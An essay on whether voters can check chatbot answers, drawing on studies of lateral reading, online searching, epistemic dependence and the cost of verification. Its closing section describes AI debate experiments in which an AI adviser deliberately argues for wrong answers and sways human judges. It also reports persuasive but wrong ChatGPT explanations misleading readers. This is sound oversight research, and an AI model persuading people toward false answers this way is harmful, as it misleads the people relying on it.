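Without teaching, few people read laterally. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, gave six tasks to 3,446 American high school students with a live internet connection, who did badly on all of them. One task was to investigate a website that claimed to publish factual reports on climate science, and 96% never discovered its links to the fossil fuel industry. In another, students watched a video that appeared to show fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries and judged whether it was strong evidence. Only three worked out that the video came from Russia.

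The same research group then tried teaching the method. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban school district to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes.

Older people seem able to learn it too. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review, reports a 2022 study by Moore and Hancock of 381 Americans aged 60 and over, some of whom took a self-paced online course. Those who took the course told true headlines from false ones 64% of the time before it and 85% afterwards, while a comparison group went from 55% to 57%. The share of course-takers who did any research before judging a headline rose from 4% to 71%. The two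 groups differed from the start, so some of the gain may come from the kind of people who took the course.

The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis, *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), which pooled 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. The studies covered lateral reading and three older ways of teaching people to judge sources. Across all four approaches, the average gain was 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), or 0.36 after a correction for unpublished studies. For the 14 lateral-reading studies it was 0.55, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people.

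In the meta-analysis, the researchers also estimated that a new lateral-reading study could find anything from a loss of 0.34 to a gain of 1.44, so a good average does not mean that a particular course will work. Training changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgments of whether a source was credible (0.29).

It is also unclear whether the gains last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial published in July 2026, tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both groups got slightly better at telling good from bad information, although some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later every group had improved,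 including the untrained one, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them.

Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a similar outcome in a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary students, where short lessons on disinformation had no long-term effect. The study, *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, compares 255 students who had such lessons within ordinary school subjects with 204 who did not. Between the first test and the last, both groups came to rate true and false news alike as somewhat more reliable.

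Longer teaching may work better. Fendt and colleagues estimate that each additional 100 minutes of lateral-reading instruction adds about 0.10 to the effect. Schools could provide that, but most adults who ask chatbots about politics will not take a course.

### When searching makes people more wrong

The strongest evidence against simply telling people to look things up comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which reports five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day the researchers picked the most popular article from each of five groups of news websites, some mainstream and some low-quality, and usually sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated an article as false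 or misleading if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict.

Participants judged whether each article's central claim was true. Some first had to search online for the highest-quality evidence they could find from another source. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who searched with people who didn't, while studies 2 to 4 asked the same people before and after searching. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share who rated an article as true.

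| Study | Articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | New | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Those from study 2, three to five months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | New, all on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | New, with browser recording | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The rises for true articles in studies 2 and 4 were small enough to be chance. In study 1, about 30% of people who had not searched believed a false article, so a rise of 5.7 points is an increase of roughly a fifth. This relative increase was between 18% and 22% in each of the first four studies. In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to false.

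Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality websites, so it seems to have made them more willing to believe whatever they had just read. In the three before-and-after studies, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people became slightly worse at telling them apart.

In study 5, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. The reliability ratings came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites. The increase in belief was concentrated among participants whose results included unreliable sites, and people who saw only highly rated sites were no more likely to believe a false article than those who had not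 searched. The researchers did not randomly assign the quality of the results, so this does not prove that the results caused the belief.

They explain the pattern with what other researchers call a *data void*, a topic or phrase for which search engines can find little except unreliable pages. Good news organisations often don't cover false stories, and fact-checks can take days or weeks to appear. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from one another. A reader who finds it on four sites may feel that she has confirmed it, but she is like Goldman's novice who hears one rumour from four people.

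The words people search for can lead them to unreliable sites. About 9% of searches simply repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap was still large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded the original article. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

One false article claimed that the United States was facing an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" brought up an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered famine" did. Almost everyone who used the phrase already believed the story.

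The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. In study 5, 62% of the people asked to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, although those who stayed were similar in the two groups. But the effect went in the same direction in all five studies and in a further experiment with different instructions.

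Not every study finds that searching does harm. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic, then rated the videos and the speakers as less credible after searching the web. The German trial also found no sign that teaching people to search for claims made them more gullible.

Wineburg and his colleagues could answer that Aslett's participants were not reading laterally. Lateral reading usually starts by asking who published a story, but these participants looked for more evidence of what the story said, some by pasting in the headline. A fact-checker would have read down the search results and noticed that no source she trusted was reporting the famine. Aslett and colleagues accept part of this, noting that the Civic Online Reasoning curriculum, which Wineburg's group developed, teaches much more than searching.

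This is a fair defence of lateral reading, but most people lack the skill. Aslett's participants had already been told to look for good evidence, so a reminder to do so is evidently not enough. Participants in the control group who searched without being prompted were also more likely to believe the false articles, so the problem does not seem to come from the instructions. Fact-checkers' quick look works because of what they already know, and advice to "do your own research" does not teach people that.

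### Checking an answer that has no website behind it

The voter who asked about immigration and wages could look up OpenAI and learn that a large technology company runs ChatGPT, but this would tell her little about whether the answer is right. The fact-checker's two-minute check of minimumwage.com applied to the whole site because the same lobbyists were behind all of it. But a chatbot's answer can draw on sources of differing quality, such as a government table, an academic review and a think tank, and the reader may not be able to tell which source each sentence came from.

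She can still read laterally about the links. It should take her a minute or so to find out that the think tank favours more immigration, which is worth knowing. Checking all three links would take about ten minutes at the pace of the fact-checkers on the minimum-wage site, and 21 at the pace of the students who succeeded. Ten minutes is all the time Wineburg and McGrew allow their responsible citizen for a ballot initiative. Most sources are easier to identify than that disguised lobbying site, so she might be faster, but even a perfect check would not show her the pages that the chatbot left out.

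If the answer has no links, the user can only search for its claims, and the evidence that this helps is weaker. Fendt and colleagues included only studies that taught people to judge sources, not those that taught only how to check claims. In the German trial, people who learned to search for claims made small gains that were no longer distinguishable after two weeks. Aslett's participants also did roughly this kind of search.

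The wording problem may be smaller with a chatbot, or just harder to see. When ChatGPT rewrites a question for its search, it might turn "engineered famine" into a neutral query about food shortages, which many of Aslett's participants did not do in their own searches. It might also keep the phrase, and the user may never find out which it did.

When she checks the answer, she may search using the chatbot's own wording. If she types "immigration has little effect on average wages", she will probably find pages that say so, perhaps the same review the chatbot used, and possibly an AI-written summary of it at the top of the results. She would do better to search for the question, or for opposing views from economists, but to do that she has to suspect that some economists disagree.

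## The view that laypeople cannot verify and need trustworthy institutions

A fact-checker who looks up a lobby group on Wikipedia checks one source by trusting another. Sceptics think that laypeople can never do much more than this on questions that need expertise. They accept that people learn from experts by trusting them, but they think no method lets a novice test whether that trust is well placed. They would focus on making institutions trustworthy.

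### Believing without the expert's reasons

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig still thinks such beliefs can be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, has none. B may have good reasons to believe that *A* has good reasons, such as knowing that A has studied the question for years. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for B to believe the claim. But B's reasons are about A, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. If B tells someone else, the chain gets longer, but someone in it must still have the evidence. When a chatbot answers without links,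 the user can't see who has the evidence, or whether anyone does.

Hardwig describes a layperson who hasn't done the expert's research, isn't competent to do it, can't assess the evidence, and may not even understand it. He says he could probably follow a study of how the mass media affect voters but couldn't judge its quality because he doesn't know the methods of social science. A voter reading a wage study is in the same position.

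He concludes that she should usually defer. She can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is any good, so she may have to accept that hers is bad even though it still seems good to her. If she asks other experts about the first one, she still depends on experts. She may rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided, she must suspend belief or choose on a basis that she admits is not rational. Goldman wrote his paper partly to offer her a better option.

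Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of those who signed the paper would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

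*Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, surveys the debate that followed. Critics, including Goldman, say that listeners usually have indirect evidence of a speaker's reliability. Miller replies that scientists sometimes announce discoveries based on defective evidence, and that listeners can't tell these announcements from sound ones. On this view, if one listener gains knowledge and another doesn't, the difference must lie in what the speaker knows. A critic could accept this and still hold that indirect evidence helps listeners judge which announcements are more likely to be true, and that this is all a voter needs.

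### Levy's argument

Neil Levy accepts that Goldman and Anderson describe real features of reliable experts, and that people look for these features. But in *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem*, he denies that these features can be used to distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly.

1. A novice needs the criteria when apparent experts contradict each other and she can't assess the evidence herself.
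2. In disputes that last, both sides have fluent speakers, qualified supporters and successes to point to, and each accuses the other of bias.
3. So she has to ask a further question, such as whether a reply is a good one, or whether government grants distort research as much as industry money does.
4. Answering that question takes knowledge of the field, which the criteria were supposed to replace.
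5. If she answers it anyway, her judgement is unreliable, since even real experts are unreliable outside their own fields.
6. In practice, people apply the criteria with the help of sources they already trust. Someone who trusts universities trusts the people to whom universities give degrees.
7. The criteria therefore extend trust that a person already has. They help people who trust well, and do little for those who are at a loss or who trust the wrong sources.

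Goldman treated skill in argument as an inconclusive sign of superior knowledge. Levy thinks it can separate people who know a topic from people who don't, but in a long-running dispute almost everyone taking part knows the topic. He expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than experts who are not good at debating. Anderson's denier of evolution fails her test only because he ignores the whale fossils. A cleverer denier would have an answer ready, and the listener would have to know some palaeontology to tell whether it was true.

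Levy draws on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero (2016) complains that philosophers study testimony through cases like a stranger giving directions, where the speaker has nothing to gain. He is interested in cases where both people know that only one of them is an expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the layperson's to give the layperson some reason for doubt. A doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault, and a political candidate wants votes. According to Levy, Guerrero holds that a convincing rebuttal shows familiarity with the issues and skill with words, both of which an impostor can acquire. Someone who profits from laypeople's trust has a reason to fake any sign of expertise they rely on.

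The independence of a consensus is a harder case, because Levy agrees that consensus is strong evidence and easy to look up. But dissenters know this too, and often attack how the consensus formed. Climate contrarians, for example, accuse climate scientists of groupthink. By Goldman's reasoning about gurus and their followers, a novice should then ask how far the scientists' views depend on one another's.

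A layperson will find that experts depend on one another a great deal, and that most of this is proper. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. The right amount of deference probably differs between fields such as computational linguistics and glaciology, and even between subfields. Only someone who knows the field can tell when deference has turned into herding. Citation counts don't help much, since a field may ignore a dissenter because his work is weak or because its members have united against him. Coady's defence of followers has the same problem, because a novice would have to know that the followers are good judges of whom to follow.

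Levy treats the remaining criteria the same way. Working brake pads show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Credentials fail as a test because contrarians have them too. For example, Frederick Seitz, who supported groups casting doubt on mainstream science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Levy compares Fox News viewers with *New York Times* readers. Hardly any of them check an expert's credentials, and most accept the experts their outlet introduces. He thinks both groups respond reasonably to the cues they get. *Misplaced trust in expertise* argues that some people hold false beliefs about the safety of Covid vaccines because they trust the wrong experts, rather than because they have lost trust in experts, which is the usual explanation.

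Levy's conclusion still allows that users can sometimes verify a chatbot's answer, because he grants that people gain knowledge by extending trust to new cases. If a voter has good reason to trust the government's statistics and finds the chatbot's figure in an official table, she has verified it. But if her neighbour trusts a website that invents figures, he can find the chatbot's false figure there and feel just as sure. On Levy's account, reminding him to check more carefully will not help him see that the website is unreliable.

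### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

People would notice the neighbour's mistake if events eventually proved him wrong, but in some fields that rarely happens. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Planes rarely crash, so an outsider has reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they award each other. In a *subtle* field, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

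Some subtle fields are linked to obvious ones. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors run. A subtle field without such links is a *cognitive island*, where a person already needs expertise to recognise it in others.

Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely cognitive islands. Good moral advice doesn't look good to someone with bad morals, and no other field seems to depend on moral results the way engineering depends on physics. He suspects that macroeconomics may be an island too. He also suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was so hard for outsiders to check that it worked like an island for a time, and he calls such a field a *cognitive swamp*.

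Political questions often have one part that is an island and another that is a swamp. In the wage example, the value judgements are an island. The causal part is probably a swamp, because no public event settles it but researchers use some of the same statistical methods in fields with clearer results, such as medicine.

People can end up in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber when they use their own judgement to choose experts, rely on those experts to check their judgement, and have no outside test of either. This improves the judgement of someone who starts out roughly right, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan looking for a moral adviser will probably pick someone who makes his worse. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, and trying harder to be fair doesn't get them out.

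Trusting everyone equally does not solve the problem either. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let anyone influence them. This openness promoted true beliefs only when people's confidence matched how often they were right, and otherwise it entrenched beliefs.

### Doing your own research

People who distrust experts often tell each other to look at the evidence for themselves. Levy (2022) argues in *Do your own research!* that this is riskier than deferring to experts on questions that require expertise. He notes that contrarians do research, despite their reputation for believing whatever they read. Online groups that opposed Covid mask rules encouraged members to analyse county infection figures and held tutorials to teach them how. Some groups banned links to outsiders' interpretations of the data.

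He argues that lay researchers run two risks. Plausible but misleading material may persuade them of something false, or they may keep a true belief but lose their justification for it after meeting many objections they can't answer. Expertise is also narrower than people think. A historian who knows the agriculture of Renaissance Italy may be unable to judge claims about the intellectual life of its cities.

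This is an argument against most first-order checking by novices, such as a voter reading three wage studies to decide which economist is right. Levy instead recommends *shallow research*, which means finding out whom to believe by reading sources that are written for non-experts and that the reader has good reason to think reliable. Someone who comes across the Holocaust denier David Irving, for example, should read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving rather than search the German archives. Levy doesn't object to deeper reading for the sake of understanding, as long as the reader doesn't expect to settle the question.

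Shallow research is very close to lateral reading. Levy and Wineburg would send the voter to many of the same pages, but Levy puts more weight on whether she already trusts the right sources. Aslett's experiments fit Levy's account fairly well, since the harm from searching was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable sites. But they also show how much shallow research depends on what the search engine returns. Levy accepts that shallow research can mislead when the media report a subject badly, but sees no reason to expect deeper research to do better in those cases.

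Levy cites a warning by Nathan Ballantyne and David Dunning that novices quickly become overconfident. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, describe a wider crisis for expertise, in which laypeople dismiss experts in favour of non-experts, and specialists make public statements outside their fields. *Playing the Expert* (2023), an essay on a University of North Carolina website, describes much of what people call research as "epistemic cosplay", in which people talk like experts but repeat the arguments of experts they chose by lay judgement. A chatbot makes this easier by supplying the arguments in the right vocabulary.

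Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) discusses specialists who judge questions outside their field. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel prizes and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical studies did not support this. Ballantyne thinks the problem is common because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, among others.

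Ballantyne argues that an expert in one field who confidently answers a question that also involves another field should become less confident, unless she has a good defence. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but outsiders are poor judges of that. She might say that her own evidence settles the matter, but then it would be odd that the debate continues. Or she might say that her skills carry over, which Ballantyne accepts can happen. In one old experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted better than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target they were shooting at. But he argues that skills often fail to carry over, and that people may not notice when this happens.

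Immigration policy is a question of this kind. If a labour economist says that immigration has lowered some wages and that the government should therefore cut it, only the first claim is within her field. A novice may not notice, because the same person, with the same credentials, makes both claims.

### Replies to the sceptics

Johnny Brennan's 2020 article gives reasons for "(reserved) optimism", in the words of its title, about whether novices can choose experts well. According to Levy, Brennan thinks people can choose better if they examine how they choose. Brennan admits that this has limits. He thinks William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, is speaking outside his field, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy adds that climate science itself relies on physicists, so Happer's training doesn't settle whether he is outside his field. Still,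 a voter who knows no economics can notice that she judges one side's economists more harshly than the other's.

Nguyen also rejects the philosopher Michael Cholbi's argument that moral experts are useless as advisers because only non-experts need advice and they can't recognise an expert. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. A person can tell that an adviser understands a moral question better than she does if the adviser keeps raising points she had missed and, on reflection, finds convincing. This helps a voter with the moral part of a political question, but less with the economics, where, as Nguyen says, plenty of people admit that they know nothing and would like expert advice in an election year.

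Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one. A novice can start from what the experts agree on. For example, two economists may accept the same employment figures and disagree only about whether native workers moved away from cities that took in many immigrants. A voter still can't settle that narrower question, but she may find that her vote doesn't depend on it.

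The teaching studies also count against part of Levy's case. He doubts that many people need to be told to check credentials and funding, but hardly any of the students in Breakstone's study found the climate website's industry links, and lessons in lateral reading help on average. However, those lessons mostly deal with disguised sponsors, and students don't have to choose between two respected economists.

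Levy's argument is strongest for long-running disputes. He reasons that if a simple check could settle one, people would have used it by now. But many chatbot mistakes concern facts with no history of dispute, such as a registration deadline. Anyone who trusts the election office can check the date on its website.

### What institutions would have to do

Levy thinks individuals can't do much better by trying harder, so he would change their surroundings. When people began buying from strangers, he writes, they could no longer rely on knowing the seller, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation developed in response. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to tell from charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

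He leaves the details open, but buying food shows what is involved. Instead of testing milk for added water, a shopper relies on an inspector who can detect it, a penalty that deters sellers from adding it, and a licence or label that shows her both exist. For chatbots, AI companies would have to publish error rates by topic, correct mistakes where users can see them, and let outsiders test political answers. They would also have to face consequences for bad results.

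Users can't penalize unreliable chatbots by themselves. Miller and Freiman describe a theory that researchers keep each other honest by rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones. One objection is that people often can't know when someone has betrayed their trust. A voter who gets a wrong answer about wages will probably never find out, so she has no reason to switch to another chatbot. Hardwig argued in a 1991 paper that even in science, institutional penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective. A published safety or accuracy policy is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

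Auditors would detect errors, and to be independent they need someone other than the chatbot companies to pay them and choose the questions. They can check dates, figures and citations against the record. They need economists to grade causal claims, but choosing the economists reopens the original dispute. On value judgements, they can test only whether a chatbot presents each side fairly.

Ratings can also mislead. Miller and Freiman report the philosopher Gloria Origgi's point that people are unsure both how well any mark of trustworthiness tracks reliability and how much weight others give it. In science, administrators like countable measures, such as journal impact factors, even when these are poor guides to a researcher's reliability. An accuracy score for chatbots could mislead in a similar way if it were based mostly on easy factual questions and users assumed it covered contested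 ones.

Shallow research depends on news organisations to report the range of reasonable expert views. Many chatbots depend on them too, and publishers that block AI companies leave more room for state-controlled outlets and campaign material. Publishers have good commercial reasons for blocking, so under the proposal, AI companies would be expected to pay for reporting or agree on other terms for sharing it.

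Levy acknowledges that a government or company with the power to promote reliable sources may abuse it. The proposal also has a gap, since it needs institutions that people on both sides already trust.

### When opposed groups trust different institutions

Political groups often don't trust the same institutions, and their trust can change quickly, as it has with US federal agencies since 2024. Nguyen calls a generally accepted way of identifying experts a *public license*, and argues that on a cognitive island people with different moral views will never agree on one. He expects something similar in economics, where libertarians and progressives may agree on who the economists are but rank them differently. An official seal on a chatbot's answer would reassure people who trust the issuer but might put off others.

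A voter can still learn from two institutions that distrust each other by looking for what each concedes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a think tank that favours immigration would accept a claim that suits it 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. By Goldman's rule, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. A group that opposes immigration might accept the same unwelcome claim 50% of the time if it is true but only 5% of the time if it is false. If this group also accepts the claim, the odds rise by a further factor of 10, and the claim is about 94% likely to be true. If the group rejects it, the probability falls to 44%, close to the even chance the voter started with.

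The calculation assumes that the two groups judge independently, and it works only when someone concedes a point. That is more likely for a figure in a government table than for an estimate of how immigration affects wages. When neither side concedes, the voter is left with Hardwig's advice to suspend belief, or to choose and admit that she lacks good grounds. She may still have to vote, and she can do so on the part of the question that concerns her values, which doesn't require expertise in economics.

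## The view that a well-designed chatbot can make checking cheap

Levy and Hardwig describe a novice who meets the evidence in the form that experts leave it. Some people who build and study AI systems think a chatbot could change that form. They would agree that the voter can't estimate how immigration affects wages. But a chatbot could do most of the work and leave her a few small steps that show whether its answer holds up. The argument has three premises:

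1. Checking an answer can take less knowledge than finding it.
2. A chatbot can arrange the evidence so that the remaining steps lie within a layperson's reach.
3. People take those steps when they cost little.

If all three are true, she could often verify an answer from the evidence itself, without first deciding which economist to trust.

### Checking can be easier than answering

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and see that they work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that people can recognise or criticise a right answer more easily than they can produce one. They treat this assumption as the basis for letting weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems.

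Parts of a political answer are hard to find but easy to check. A voter may not know which government table gives the number of foreign-born workers, but she can read the figure once a chatbot opens the table at the right row. If a politician says that no published study has found a wage loss from immigration, finding a counterexample might take her a day, but recognising one takes a minute.

Causal estimates are harder to check than arithmetic. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives a result that no further evidence could change. But a voter who checks a study of immigration and wages has to spot what might distort its comparison, and even economists disagree about how to correct for that. Checking such an estimate takes nearly as much knowledge as making it. Omissions may be even harder to detect. To discover that the chatbot left out the best study on the other side, the voter would have to search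 about as widely as the chatbot should have.

### Arranging the evidence

A chatbot can help ordinary users check some statements that otherwise only experts could assess. It can explain "elasticity of substitution", quote the one sentence in a 40-page review that bears on the user's question, and separate the recorded figures from the economists' estimates. The objection is that the chatbot also selects the evidence the user sees, and if it has made a mistake, it will present the evidence in a way that fits the mistake.

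Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 online workers, who each judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation from ChatGPT with its verdict, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

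| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read the chatbot's explanation were right 74% of the time, and people who read the passages were right 73% of the time. Checking took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages, so the chatbot made it much faster. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted a passage, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

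When ChatGPT argued both sides of a claim, people accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers, and they did no better than people who read only the passages. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim put him third and its argument against put him fifth, which was correct, and both cited Wikipedia. A reader without the passages could do little except judge which argument sounded better.

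This experiment used a mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right on only 78% of the claims. Current chatbots are much more accurate, so their users should see fewer wrong explanations. But the experiment gives no reason to think that people would notice the ones that remain.

### What a check is worth

Some research suggests that people check more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, two documents containing the evidence were one click away on the same page. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, between 10% and 28% clicked.

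But people also used explanations as a substitute for the evidence. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got a written explanation. People who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less. Opening the documents did not always help, since participants still accepted 36% of the system's wrong verdicts.

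Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Checking pays when

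chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from a wrong belief > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a $20 part will fit his dishwasher. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a check would catch half of its errors, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 = $2 to him. If he values his time at $15 an hour, $2 is worth eight minutes, so a ten-minute check isn't worthwhile but a one-minute check is. A designer who shortens the check from ten minutes to one therefore gives him a good reason to do it, even if he is no more conscientious than before.

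If the chatbot improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth $0.20 by the same calculation, which is less than the value of one minute of his time. He is then right to stop checking, although he will miss the few remaining errors.

The model also assumes that checks never do harm, but a check can lead someone to reject a right answer. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who read passages instead of the explanation did 19 points better when ChatGPT was wrong and 8 points worse when it was right. On those figures, the passages improve average accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong on more than about 30% of claims, and they also take extra time. The 30% figure is rough because the claims ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder for everyone.

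### Why politics is different

A person who is wrong about a dishwasher part loses $20, but a voter who is wrong about how immigration affects wages loses almost nothing, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the election. The economist Anthony Downs used this reasoning in 1957 to argue that for most citizens, the personal benefit of learning about politics doesn't justify the effort. People now call this *rational ignorance*.

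If the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, voting for the wrong candidate costs her a tenth of a cent on average. With the same error and detection rates as before, a check is worth a hundredth of a cent, which at $15 an hour pays for about a fortieth of a second. Even that assumes that this one claim would change her vote. A chatbot designed to cut the check from ten minutes to one would still take far more of her time than the check is worth.

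Her reason to check therefore has to come from somewhere else, possibly duty. If she votes for the sake of everyone, and the better candidate is worth an average of $100 to each of 330 million Americans, a wrong vote costs the country $3,300 on average. If there is one chance in a hundred that the claim about wages changes her vote, the expected loss is $33 and the check is worth $3.30, enough to justify ten minutes. These numbers are invented, and she would also have to know which candidate is better for other people, but the example shows that checking can be rational for a conscientious voter.

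Other people check because they are curious or enjoy politics. They will probably use an easy check the most, but many of them already have a side and may look hardest for errors in the answers they dislike. Practical questions are an exception to Downs's argument, because someone who cares about voting suffers a real loss if she gets the registration deadline wrong and can't vote.

Experiments usually remove this problem by paying people. Warren and colleagues paid participants £4.50 for about half an hour, with looking at evidence as their task, an incentive that a voter at home doesn't have.

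### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious way to divide the work, which they called debate. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. If the judge can't assess a criticism, the other system can criticise it in turn, until, with luck, they reach a point the judge can settle. The researchers meant debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a chatbot could also stage such a debate for a voter, supplying both of the experts in Goldman's problem and making them answer each other.

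Debate works only if a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Khan and colleagues found support for this using questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges could not. Over three rounds, the debaters made short arguments and quoted from the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. These judges were the 21 who did best in a trial phase, out of 30 recruited, so ordinary users might do worse.

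#### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The judges of those stories had no reason to want a particular answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, because people already had strong views on the subject. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

They surveyed 650 Americans about their beliefs and, after several rounds of screening, recruited 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge said whether a claim was true or false, questioned the AI system or systems over three rounds, and then answered again. The systems cited sources, but the judges could not open them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before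 and after 448 sessions of each type.

| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 56.0 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Mainstream judges ended 15 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser made them less accurate. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it about 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time. Sceptical judges ended about five points more accurate with debate than with an adviser, a difference small enough to be chance.

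The comparison is flawed because the debate judges were practised and hand-picked. All 68 judges did the adviser sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 51 judges' answers beforehand were about as accurate as the full group's, but this measures their knowledge of COVID-19 rather than their ability to weigh an argument.

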